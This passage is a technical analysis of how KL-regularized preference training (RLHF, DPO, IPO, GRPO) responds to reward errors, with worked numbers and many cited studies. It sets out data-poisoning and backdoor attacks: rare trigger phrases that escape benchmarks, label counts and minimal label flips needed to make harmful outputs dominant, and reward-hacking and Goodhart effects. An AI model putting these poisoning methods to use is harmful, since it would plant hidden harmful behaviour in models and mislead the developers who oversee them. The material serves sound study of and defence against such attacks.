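The same threshold appears in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), which also uses β for the inverse of the β here. The paper studies a model with one good output and a set of bad ones with a small total probability. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for the bad ones, but an automated judge gives the bad ones a positive score γ. In the notation here, g = 1 and δ = 1 + γ, so the bad outputs together become as likely as the good one once β falls to γ divided by the log-odds of a good output. The analysis assumes at least this much optimization pressure, because with less the judge's errors may do little visible damage.

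The change around the threshold is abrupt. Suppose the prior mass is one in a million, δ = 1 and g = 0, so that the clean reward neither favors nor disfavors the region and p is also one in a million at every β. The poisoned optimum then gives the region a probability of about 0.015% at β = 0.2, 2.2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. This probability reaches 50% at about β = 0.072, and it rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062.

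A developer who sampled 1,000 responses at β = 0.2 would probably notice nothing, because there is an 86% chance that none would come from the poisoned region. At β = 0.1, about 22 of the 1,000 would come from it, and at β = 0.05, nearly all of them would.

In this example, the region ends up with most of the probability even though the reference policy is 99.9999% confident. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is confident, because the change in a region's probability contains the factor prior mass × (1 − prior mass), which is then close to zero. This is right while the penalty is strong. But that factor is multiplied by the difference between the two exponential averages, divided by Z, which can grow as large as 1/(prior mass) and cancel it.

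Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the tilt exactly for a real language model. They used trivia questions on which the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and restricted the model to that answer and the correct one so they could read both probabilities directly. The judge was the same language model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. At β = 0.25 (4 in the paper), tilting toward the judge's scores raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. A flaw in a training algorithm can't explain this rise, because the policy came straight from the formula. If all the questions were alike, the formula would put δ − g at about 0.7. The true reward, which was 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, would have lowered a 3.1% chance of error on a question to about 0.06%.

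### Responses with equal rewards

Two responses with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy at every β. This matters most when a program checks the answers. A checker that gives +1 to correct answers and −1 to wrong ones can at worst also give +1 to some wrong answers. Those wrong answers then have the same reward as the correct ones, so optimization doesn't make them more likely relative to the correct ones.

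Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 2% of the time, and other wrong answers 88% of the time.

| β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 14.7% | 11.8% |
| 0.1 | 83.3% | 16.7% | under 0.0001% |

The accepted wrong answers become eight times more common, but they never exceed one sixth of the responses, because the reference policy produces five correct answers for each of them. In terms of the deficit, δ is 2, while g is about 0.93 at β = 0.5 and 1.77 at β = 0.1. As β falls further, g approaches 2 from below, and (δ − g)/β levels off at about 2.28. If the reference policy gave correct answers only 0.1% of the time, the accepted wrong answers would end up making up 95% of the responses.

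Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call the optimum a filter because it changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not their relative probabilities. Their example is small enough to check, with 64 multiplication problems and 100 possible answers to each. In the starting model, the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones, averaged over problems, was 12.8%, and the optimum leaves it the same for every β. Training on a shared network did change this share, so they use the formula as a baseline for measuring the departure.

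They also warn that when accepted responses are pooled across prompts, the share that are wrong will drift even if every prompt keeps its own mix. Suppose the model's answers to one prompt are 89% correct and 1% wrong but accepted, and its answers to another are 5% correct and 5% wrong but accepted. Across both prompts, 6% of accepted answers are wrong. Under a very weak penalty, the model gives accepted answers to both prompts nearly every time, and the pooled figure rises to 26%, though neither prompt's mix has changed. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this effect alone raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

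If every response in A receives the same reward error δ, their probabilities relative to one another stay the same as under the clean reward. The most common poisoned outputs are therefore the ones that the reference policy and the clean reward already favored. For example, a forbidden answer in fluent, typical prose will be far more common than an equally overscored one in odd phrasing.

When β is small, a tiny reward error can strongly favor one of two responses that were equally likely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at a coefficient such as 0.001 the optimum effectively has a single solution, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At that β, an error of 0.01 makes one of the two responses about 22,000 times as likely as the other. When two responses have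 exactly equal rewards, however, lowering β does not increase the relative probability of the rarer one. The researchers propose raising the rewards of good but rare responses. If one good response is 100 times rarer than another, its reward must rise by β log 100, which is 0.46 at β = 0.1. This deliberate reward error cancels the difference in prior probability, and in their experiments it made the outputs more varied without lowering their quality.

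### The cost under the clean reward

The shortfall identity from the derivation of the optimum gives the price of training on the wrong reward. Judged by the clean objective, any policy falls short of the clean optimum by β times its KL divergence from that optimum. For a response in A, the log-ratio of the poisoned to the clean optimum is δ/β − log(1 − p + p e^(δ/β)). For any other response it is only the second term. Averaging over the poisoned optimum, which produces A with probability q, and multiplying by β gives

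cost = qδ − β log(1 − p + p e^(δ/β))

The term qδ is the average reward from the error alone under the poisoned optimum. The logarithmic term is how much the error raises the maximum of the corrupted objective. The first term is larger, so the clean part of the objective must have fallen by the difference.

In the example with a prior mass of 1%, g = 1 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.00003 for an error of 0.5, 0.009 for an error of 1 and 0.81 for an error of 1.5. Tripling the error from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the loss by about 30,000. For errors much smaller than β, the loss grows more slowly. It is about p(1 − p)δ²/(2β), so doubling the error quadruples it.

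Weakening the KL penalty can reduce the loss from a reward error. Suppose p is fixed at one in a million, δ = 1, and the region's responses are as good as the others by the clean reward. The loss is 0.0001 at β = 0.2, 0.019 at β = 0.1 and 0.69 at β = 0.05. It peaks at about 0.77 near β = 0.06 and falls toward zero as β shrinks further, because the only loss is the KL penalty for concentrating on the region, and a small β makes that penalty small. If the region's responses are instead 1 point worse by the clean reward and the error is larger than 1, the loss approaches 1 as β approaches zero, because the policy comes to give only those responses.

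A reward error can be tiny on average over ordinary outputs and still do large damage. With p at one in a million and δ = 1, the mean squared error of the corrupted reward over the clean optimum's responses is also one in a million, yet at β = 0.05 the corrupted optimum scores 0.69 lower on the clean KL-penalized objective. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this loss is at most 1/(2β) times the variance of the error over the outputs that were checked, times a coverage factor. That factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any optimum on the path from one reward to the other and its probability among the checked outputs. Checking only typical outputs makes the variance tiny but the coverage factor enormous. Here the bound is about 10, so the tiny average error does not guarantee a small loss.

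The identity also extends beyond single responses. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for decisions made over many steps, with the divergence taken between distributions over whole sequences of events. Finding a policy whose value is within ε of the best is therefore the same problem as learning the optimal distribution to within a KL divergence of ε/β. At β = 0.01, a policy can be within 0.05 of the optimal value and still be 5 nats away from the optimal distribution. Because the gap in value is a poor measure of how much the two policies differ, a developer who cares about rare harmful outputs should also check q.

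### Triggers

So far the prompt has been fixed. An attacker who uses a trigger corrupts the scores only on prompts that contain a certain phrase. Such prompts may be very rare, but their rarity does not protect the optimal policy.

The objective is an average of separate objectives, one for each prompt, as Tomihari and Sato note in their proof of the optimum. If a prompt makes up 1/10,000 of the training set, its reward and its penalty are both multiplied by 1/10,000, so this factor does not affect which policy is best for that prompt. The prior mass in the formula must therefore be the region's probability given a prompt with the trigger.

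The formula needs the probability of a harmful answer given a triggered prompt, and using the share of all outputs instead gives a very different result. Suppose one training prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the reference policy gives a harmful answer to 1% of those prompts. Harmful answers to triggered prompts then make up one in a million of all its outputs. With δ − g = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the correct input of 1% shows that the poisoned optimum gives a harmful answer to 60% of triggered prompts. Using one in a million would predict only 0.015%.

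The prior mass may also vary across triggered prompts. Because the formula is nonlinear, averaging its results over prompts differs from applying it to the average prior mass. Suppose the prior mass is one in a million for half of the triggered prompts and 10% for the other half. With the same δ − g and β, the poisoned optimum produces the region on 0.015% of responses to the first half and 94% of responses to the second, or about 47% overall. Applying the formula to the average prior mass of 5% would give 89%. The same trigger and reward error can therefore produce an attack that usually works on some requests and almost never works on others.

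The rarer the trigger, the less the clean objective falls on average. If it falls by 0.81 on each triggered prompt and one prompt in 10,000 has the trigger, the average over all prompts falls by about 0.00008. No ordinary benchmark would detect that drop, but anyone who knows the trigger phrase gets the poisoned behavior most of the time.

Rarity can also matter in actual training, because if triggered prompts are rare, the algorithm has few chances to learn from them. If the training set contains no triggered prompts, the objective puts no weight on them, so every policy for those prompts is equally good under the objective. The corrupted scores are never used, and the model's behavior after the trigger depends on how its training on other prompts generalizes.

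## How large a reward error can be, and whether it is bounded

The multiplier e^(δ/β) is bounded only if δ is bounded, and the formula does not limit δ. How large δ can get depends on where the reward comes from. A program that checks answers gives scores in a fixed range, whereas a reward model trained on human choices can give a score of any size.

### From label odds to reward gaps

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the rewards gives

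r(y₁) − r(y₀) = log(P/(1 − P))

where P is the share of labels that prefer y₁. A reward model that fits its data exactly therefore turns the log-odds of the labels into a difference in reward. If labelers prefer responses in A to other responses 90% of the time, and responses within each group score the same, the gap is log 9, or 2.2. The optimal policy multiplies the region's reference odds by exp(gap/β), which equals

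(P/(1 − P))^(1/β)

At β = 1 the multiplier is 9. At β = 0.1 it is 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, and a region with a prior mass of one in a million ends up with 99.97% of the probability. Even a 60% majority multiplies the odds by 58 at β = 0.1.

The reward error δ is the log-odds of the corrupted labels minus the log-odds of the clean ones. If honest labelers would prefer A only 20% of the time, A's clean deficit g is 1.4, and raising the share of labels that favor A to 90% takes an error of 3.6. An attacker who can only add labels needs seven labels favoring A for every honest label to reach that share. But if the attack uses a trigger phrase that appears in no honest data, the attacker supplies every label on the prompts that contain it and can make them all favor A.

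### Labels that all point one way

If people always prefer one response to another (P = 1), the log-odds are infinite, so the fitted reward gap diverges and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability at every β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which uses τ for β, concludes that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

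Small samples often produce unanimous labels even when the true preference is not unanimous. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the true preference is 80%, but the few available labels all agree. At that rate, three labels will all favor the better response 51% of the time. With one label per pair, every pair looks deterministic.

Reward models in practice give finite scores because their training stops short of an exact fit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting, which developers encourage by regularizing the reward model, is crucial for keeping the final policy near the reference policy. A simple case shows how the bound arises. Let n unanimous labels determine a single gap Δ, and let the developer add a penalty of λΔ²/2 to the training loss. The best fit then satisfies

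Δ(1 + e^Δ) = n/λ

With λ = 1, ten labels give a gap Δ of 1.6, a hundred give 3.4 and a thousand give 5.2. Early stopping also limits the gap. Gradient descent on unanimous labels increases Δ at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^Δ), so the gap eventually grows with the logarithm of training time. Training ten times longer then adds about 2.3 to the gap, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the region's odds by about ten billion.

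DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough, every minimum of the DPO loss gives the rejected responses zero probability. β affects how fast training approaches this limit but does not change the limit. Because the loss depends only on the ratio between the preferred and rejected responses, some minima also give the preferred responses almost no probability and put nearly all the probability on text outside the dataset.

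Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy, which uses the preference probability itself as the reward instead of its log-odds. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the reward can't change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by more than a factor of e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The limit is lower for an isolated pair with unanimous labels. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), whose preferences are all deterministic, uses IPO because its loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap is exactly 1/(2β), which is a factor of 148 at β = 0.1. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO overfit in a synthetic experiment where IPO could avoid overfitting.

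In later work, Fisch and colleagues accept this diagnosis but prefer a different remedy. They bring back an explicit reward model, which a developer can regularize, and train the policy until its log-ratios match that model's reward gaps. In their experiments, this method performed about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

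*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a counterexample to IPO's bound. The dataset compares two responses, and IPO fixes the ratio of their probabilities. The policy can still move most of its probability to a third response, absent from the data, without changing the loss, and its KL divergence from the reference policy can then grow without limit. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained with DPO or IPO got significantly worse at commonsense and mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the preference data. Models trained with a method that adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy kept their scores. Bounding the gap between labeled responses therefore limits what an attacker can do with those responses, but does not limit changes to the rest of the distribution.

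### Rewards with a fixed range

If the clean and corrupted rewards both lie between a and b, the error cannot exceed b − a. The error is at most 2 for a checker that gives +1 or −1, and at most 1 for a judge that scores from 0 to 1, however corrupted they are.

A bounded error can still have a very large effect. An error of 2 multiplies a region's odds by up to e⁴, or about 55, at β = 0.5, and by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, at β = 0.1. The fixed range helps more because a wrong answer can at most tie with a correct one. But with a learned reward, tampered labels can make the poisoned region score higher than every honest response.

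Developers can impose a range on a learned reward by clipping it. If scores are capped at 2, a poisoned response that would have scored 20 ties with a good one that would have scored 3. Keeping the multiplier at or below 100 at β = 0.1 requires a range of no more than 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46. Clipping that tightly would also erase many score differences that reflect quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) warns that clipping can itself make a reward wrong. For example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. The paper considers clipping safer when the reward is only a stand-in for the real goal, as in Atari games, where researchers clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

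### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also study rewards with no upper bound. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. If U is heavy-tailed, the normalizing constant Z, which is the average of exp(U/β), is infinite at every β, so the tilted policy does not exist.

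The proof constructs policies with high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. It raises the probability that the reward exceeds a threshold t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of outputs on the same side of the threshold. Rewards above the threshold are at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The table uses c = 10 and a reference policy whose reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1, which makes its average reward 2. The last column gives the KL divergence for the same change when the reward has a light tail, exceeding x with probability e^(−x).

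| Threshold | Reference probability of exceeding it | New probability | New average reward | KL (nats), heavy tail | KL (nats), light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 21.8 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 22.0 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 22.0 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, raising the threshold shrinks the KL penalty toward zero while the gain stays the same. A larger c gives a larger gain, and a high enough threshold again makes the KL divergence negligible, so the penalized objective has no maximum at any β. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed utility returns to its reference value as the KL divergence approaches zero. A policy can thus have an enormous proxy reward, a tiny penalty and no more true utility than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after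 Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that average utility under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The tilt explains why. Its weight exp((V + X)/β) is a product of one factor for V and another for X, so when the two are independent, the error does not affect the distribution of V. For a normally distributed utility with variance v, the average rises by v/β, exactly as it would with a perfect reward. (The argument needs the average of exp(V/β) to be finite, which is true of a normal distribution at every β but not of every light-tailed one.)

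Kwa and colleagues concede that independence does not seem to hold in practice. In one of their counterexamples, utility is normal with variance 1, and the error has mean zero at every level of utility. The error has variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Strong optimization selects responses from the middle range, because only those responses can have large errors, and average utility never rises above 1.

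If utility and error are jointly normal, the tilt changes average utility by (v + c)/β, where v is the variance of utility and c is the covariance of utility and error. With v = 1, an error variance of 4 and c = −1.5, the change is −0.5/β, so average utility falls without limit as the penalty weakens. This happens even though the error is light-tailed, because the error tends to be larger for worse responses. An attacker who inflates the scores of harmful text creates this kind of dependence on purpose.

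Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that too much optimization against a reward model reduced true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence also explains this result. Light-tailed, independent errors would not have had that effect.

Related work models optimization differently, by keeping only responses whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, under this model, the tail of the error determines whether over-optimization is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normal and the goal has the larger variance, selecting on the proxy keeps improving the goal whatever their covariance. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed error that tends to be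 large when the goal is small. In one version, selecting responses with a proxy score above 100 cuts the average goal from 1 to about 0.0001, and higher thresholds push it toward zero, its minimum.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models for heavy tails: Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none likely enough under Llama for the score to outweigh the KL penalty. The researchers take this as evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed, since they could not search every string and the tail of the total score is only a guide to the tail of its error.

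More recent evidence agrees, at least for ordinary prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that commonly used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, so the main experiment had to transform the rewards to obtain heavy tails. In a second experiment, a token-level attack produced heavy-tailed scores by exploiting the reward model's own vulnerabilities. Random samples from a reference policy may therefore reveal little about the scores an attacker can reach.

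As Kwa and colleagues note, a reward on a finite set of responses cannot strictly have a heavy tail. A language model with a length limit has only finitely many responses, so Z is finite and an optimal policy exists. But the penalty may need to be extremely strong. By the earlier takeover formula, a group of responses with score x and probability 1/x² takes over once β falls below about x/(2 log x). That threshold is about 11 for a score of 100 and 543 for a score of 10,000. If the probability is e^(−x) instead, the threshold stays near 1 whatever the score, so a single moderate β prevents takeover at every score.

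Some researchers also use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense, for bounded rewards. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales the proxy to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that a fraction u^(1/κ) of responses score within u of the maximum. At κ = 0.25, one response in 10,000 scores above 0.9, and at κ = 4 more than half do. The paper calls the second case heavy-tailed and recommends more cautious selection there. In this sense, the term describes how common scores near the maximum are, and Z stays finite because the reward is bounded.

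Even with an unbounded reward, training will not necessarily find a catastrophic policy. Kwa and colleagues describe the low-KL policies as one of many families of policies that score well, and they expect that training will more often increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

### From a target policy to poisoned data

An attacker usually starts from the behavior they want and works back to the data. The backward formula that DPO uses gives the reward that would produce it:

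r(y) = β log(target(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

Any target policy that can produce the same set of responses as the reference policy is optimal for some reward, and the required reward gaps are proportional to β. For a region of responses, the required gap is β times the intended change in the region's log-odds. Together with the Bradley-Terry fit, this gap determines the share of labels that must favor the region. The table shows this share for an attacker who wants the optimal policy to produce responses in the region 90% of the time.

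| Prior mass | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53.4% | 66.4% | 96.8% |
| One in a million | 57.9% | 83.2% | 99.97% |

At β = 0.02 the attacker needs only a slight majority of the labels, even for a region that the reference policy almost never produces, whereas at β = 0.5 the labels must be nearly unanimous.

Nika and colleagues prove how much poisoned data is enough for an attack when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the policy has a similar form. Their bound for RLHF has a term proportional to β² and to the square of the target policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, less a small tolerance. Halving β cuts this part of the bound to a quarter. A second term grows with the size of the clean dataset.

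The β² comes from the reward model's own regularization. The paper shows that about λ‖w‖²/0.28 comparisons are enough when the attacker writes the whole dataset, where w is the vector of reward weights the attacker wants and λ is the regularization strength. Since w is proportional to β, this number is proportional to β².

Suppose the reward has a single feature, equal to 1 for responses in A and 0 for ordinary ones, and λ = 1. Raising A from one in a million to 90% then requires a weight of 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 8.0 at β = 0.5, for which the bound gives 10 and 231 comparisons. The attack needs so few comparisons at β = 0.5 because it uses pairs that differ by only about 0.16 in the feature and always labels them the same way. The model fits a reward gap of only 1.3 on those pairs, but the same slope produces a gap of 8.0 between responses in A and ordinary ones. An attacker who could only compare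 responses in A with ordinary ones would need about 24,000 unanimous labels at β = 0.5.

These numbers are sufficient, but a better attack might succeed with smaller ones. They apply to an attacker who knows the whole setup and can write a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. It is unclear whether the results extend to large networks whose features change during training.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker attacker, an annotator who can flip labels but cannot write responses. With fixed features, the fitted reward depends on the labels only through one weighted sum per feature. Many sets of flips produce the same sums, so the attacker can choose the set with the fewest flips. For example, if two comparisons have feature differences of 1 and 0.2, changing the first label moves the sum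 five times as far as changing the second. The paper treats this choice as an optimization problem, and solving it can reduce the number of flips in an existing attack without changing the reward it produces. The theory lets the attacker change label probabilities by fractions, but experiments with actual labels also needed significantly fewer flips, especially when there were few features relative to the amount of data.

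Nika and colleagues also prove that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves farther from the reference policy. If the attacker writes all the data and both methods use the same features and λ, their bounds imply that an attacker needs at least about 1/β² times as many poisoned comparisons for DPO as are enough for RLHF, or 100 times as many at β = 0.1. But when the clean dataset is large and the target is near the reference policy, their lower bound for DPO is negative and so gives no information.

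The resistance that Nika and colleagues find in DPO seems to contradict Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who consider DPO the less protected method. The results differ because Nika and colleagues analyze a version of DPO that adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between the policy's parameters and those of the reference policy. Standard DPO has no such term, so unanimous labels can push its log-ratios toward infinity at any β. The resistance therefore depends on λ, and a developer who uses the standard loss cannot count on it.

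## The KL coefficient, measured against the scale of the reward

A KL coefficient of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 reward points for each nat of divergence. How strongly this restrains the policy depends on the scale of the reward. If a checker scores answers +1 or −1, accepting a wrong answer can multiply that answer's odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, at this coefficient. If the checker scores answers 1 or 0 instead, the same mistake can multiply them by only e¹⁰, about 22,000.

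Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, give the reward and the penalty separate weights, *a* and λ. Dividing the objective by *a* doesn't change which policy is best, and it leaves a single coefficient, β = λ/*a*. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

The reward's scale can also change by accident. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training on samples that over-represent rewarded responses by a factor α. Without a correction, this multiplies the reward term by α but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. In a test with α above 1, the distorted objective kept rising, but the intended one peaked around step 70 and then fell. With α below 1, the reward leveled off much lower, as it would under a stronger penalty.

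### Dividing rewards by their standard deviation

GRPO, the algorithm behind many current reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average doesn't change the optimum, but dividing by s shrinks or widens the gaps between rewards by a factor of 1/s, so the effective KL coefficient is β × s.

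Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works this out for rewards of 0 and 1. If a policy passes the check with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)). With β = 0.1, the effective coefficient is 0.05 on a prompt that the policy passes half the time and 0.01 on one that it passes 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where success is very rare or almost certain.

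The standard deviation also moves as the policy improves. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, Mroueh's update is

log-odds of new p = log-odds of reference p + 1/(β√(p(1 − p)))

where the p on the right is the pass rate before the update. Starting from 10% with β = 1, the pass rate goes to 76%, then 53%, and settles at about 45%. Without the division, the optimum at β = 1 would be 23%.

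Dividing by the standard deviation can make the size of a reward error irrelevant. If all ordinary responses to a prompt score the same and the poisoned ones score δ more, the standard deviation is proportional to δ, so δ cancels. An error of 0.01 then has the same effect as an error of 10. The division also limits the effect of very large errors. If one response in a group of 16 is poisoned, its score is at most 4.1 standard deviations above the average of the others. If every response in the group gets the same score, the reward term vanishes for that prompt and only the penalty acts.

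### Averaging over tokens

The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses is a sum of per-token terms (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). Training code often averages over tokens instead of summing, and the effect depends on what it averages.

In the GRPO objective that Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, write down, the reward and the penalty sit inside the same average over a response's tokens. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, puts both inside an average over all the tokens in a group. Either way, the division applies to both terms, so their balance stays the same. Averaging only the penalty is another matter: for responses of 1,000 tokens, a coefficient of 0.1 on the average KL per token is a coefficient of 0.0001 on the KL of the response. (Errors in the gradient of the KL term are a separate problem, which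 affects whether training reaches the optimum.)

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that the KL penalty for altering a passage grows with the number of tokens in it, while the penalty for a single decision, such as whether to stop, does not. If a poisoned behavior depends on one early choice, such as complying with a request instead of refusing it, and the rest of the response follows the reference policy, a longer response does not increase the penalty.

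### Published coefficients

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, performed poorly with KL coefficients of 0 and 2, and best with a coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02.

Several recent runs use a KL coefficient of 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses it for R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) uses it in a GRPO run on reasoning problems, and *Paved with True Intents* (2026) uses it to train a safety classifier. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which studies models that review scientific papers, uses 0.1. Shah and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 on mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1.

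*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for grade-school mathematics and 0.04 for models trained from scratch. In the second case, the penalty measured distance from the policy that generated the latest batch. Such a penalty limits the size of each update but does not tie the model to its starting point.

The table gives the multiplier e^(δ/β) for an error of one standard deviation wherever the scale of the reward is known.

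| Run | KL coefficient | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| **History** | | |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 0.01–0.02 | – |
| **Current practice, 2025–2026** | | |
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁴³⁴ |
| GRPO run in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* | 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| GRPO on grade-school mathematics, in *Target Policy Optimization* | 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Safety classifier, in *Paved with True Intents* | 0.001 | – |
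| Shah and colleagues, weakest penalty | 0.05 | at most e¹⁰, about 22,000 |
| Shah and colleagues, strongest penalty | 1 | at most e^0.5, about 1.6 |
| *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | – |
| *DeepTool* | 0 | no limit |
| DAPO, Olmo 3, GLM-4.5 | no penalty | no limit |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo, Skywork-OR1 | no penalty | no limit |

The figures for Shah and colleagues are upper limits because the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is never more than 0.5.

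A multiplier of 10⁴³⁴ is no limit in practice, so a KL coefficient of 0.001 on standardized rewards constrains the optimal policy hardly more than no penalty would. At that coefficient, a region with a prior mass of one in a million takes up half of the optimal policy's responses once its reward error exceeds its deficit in clean reward by 0.014 standard deviations. At a coefficient of 0.1, the excess would have to be 100 times as large.

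The penalty can still affect a finite run. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Skywork-OR1 team tried a KL term and saw the divergence fall quickly toward zero while scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty limited the growth of response length. Both teams left it out, whereas Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large gains. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when the only reward came at the end of a response. Xu and colleagues found that a very small penalty kept training stable, but that dropping it sometimes gave better results.

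### A fixed coefficient and a fixed budget

Developers can also limit the KL divergence from the reference policy to B nats. The policy with the highest average reward within that limit is again an exponential tilt, with β set so that the divergence equals B. (If the policy can reach the maximum reward with a divergence below B, the limit has no effect.) Under a fixed limit, the units of the reward don't matter, because doubling all the rewards doubles the matching β and leaves the policy unchanged.

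A fixed coefficient β also limits the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, though loosely. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, so its divergence cannot exceed its gain in average reward divided by β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001.

A budget puts a ceiling on the probability of the poisoned region, whatever the reward error. Let m be the region's prior mass and q its probability under the trained policy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with faulty checkers, splits the KL divergence exactly into a part for the shift between two groups of responses and a part for changes within each group. The second part is never negative. The cheapest way to reach a given q therefore leaves the proportions within each group as they were, and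 the largest q that a budget allows satisfies

q log(q/m) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − m)) = B

With a prior mass of one in a million and a budget of 10 nats, the solution is q = 0.763, which makes the first term 10.34 and the second −0.34.

| Prior mass | B = 1 nat | B = 3 nats | B = 5 nats | B = 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 26% | 41% | 76% |
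| One in a billion | 5.9% | 17% | 27% | 52% |

A policy that puts all its probability on a region with probability m under the reference policy has a KL divergence of at least log(1/m) nats from the reference, which is 13.8 nats when m is one in a million. A smaller KL limit, B, allows the region a share of responses slightly larger than B/log(1/m). A limit of one nat lets such a region grow from one response in a million to almost one in ten.

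A ceiling on the KL divergence helps most against large errors. If the one-in-a-million region's clean deficit were zero, an error of 5 would give it practically all of the probability at a fixed β of 0.1, while a ceiling of 10 nats would hold it to 76%. But a ceiling can do worse than a fixed β against small errors. If all the other responses score the same, the optimal policy uses all 10 nats to favor the poisoned region, even for an error of 0.01. A fixed β of 0.1 would raise the region's odds by only about 11%. In a real run, the policy would also use some of the nats to favor responses that are genuinely better.

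KL budgets usually apply to the average over prompts, so they allow large changes on prompts with a rare trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger phrase, switching completely to the poisoned behavior on those prompts adds only 0.0014 nats to the average. The 76% ceiling holds for a single prompt only if the budget applies to that prompt.

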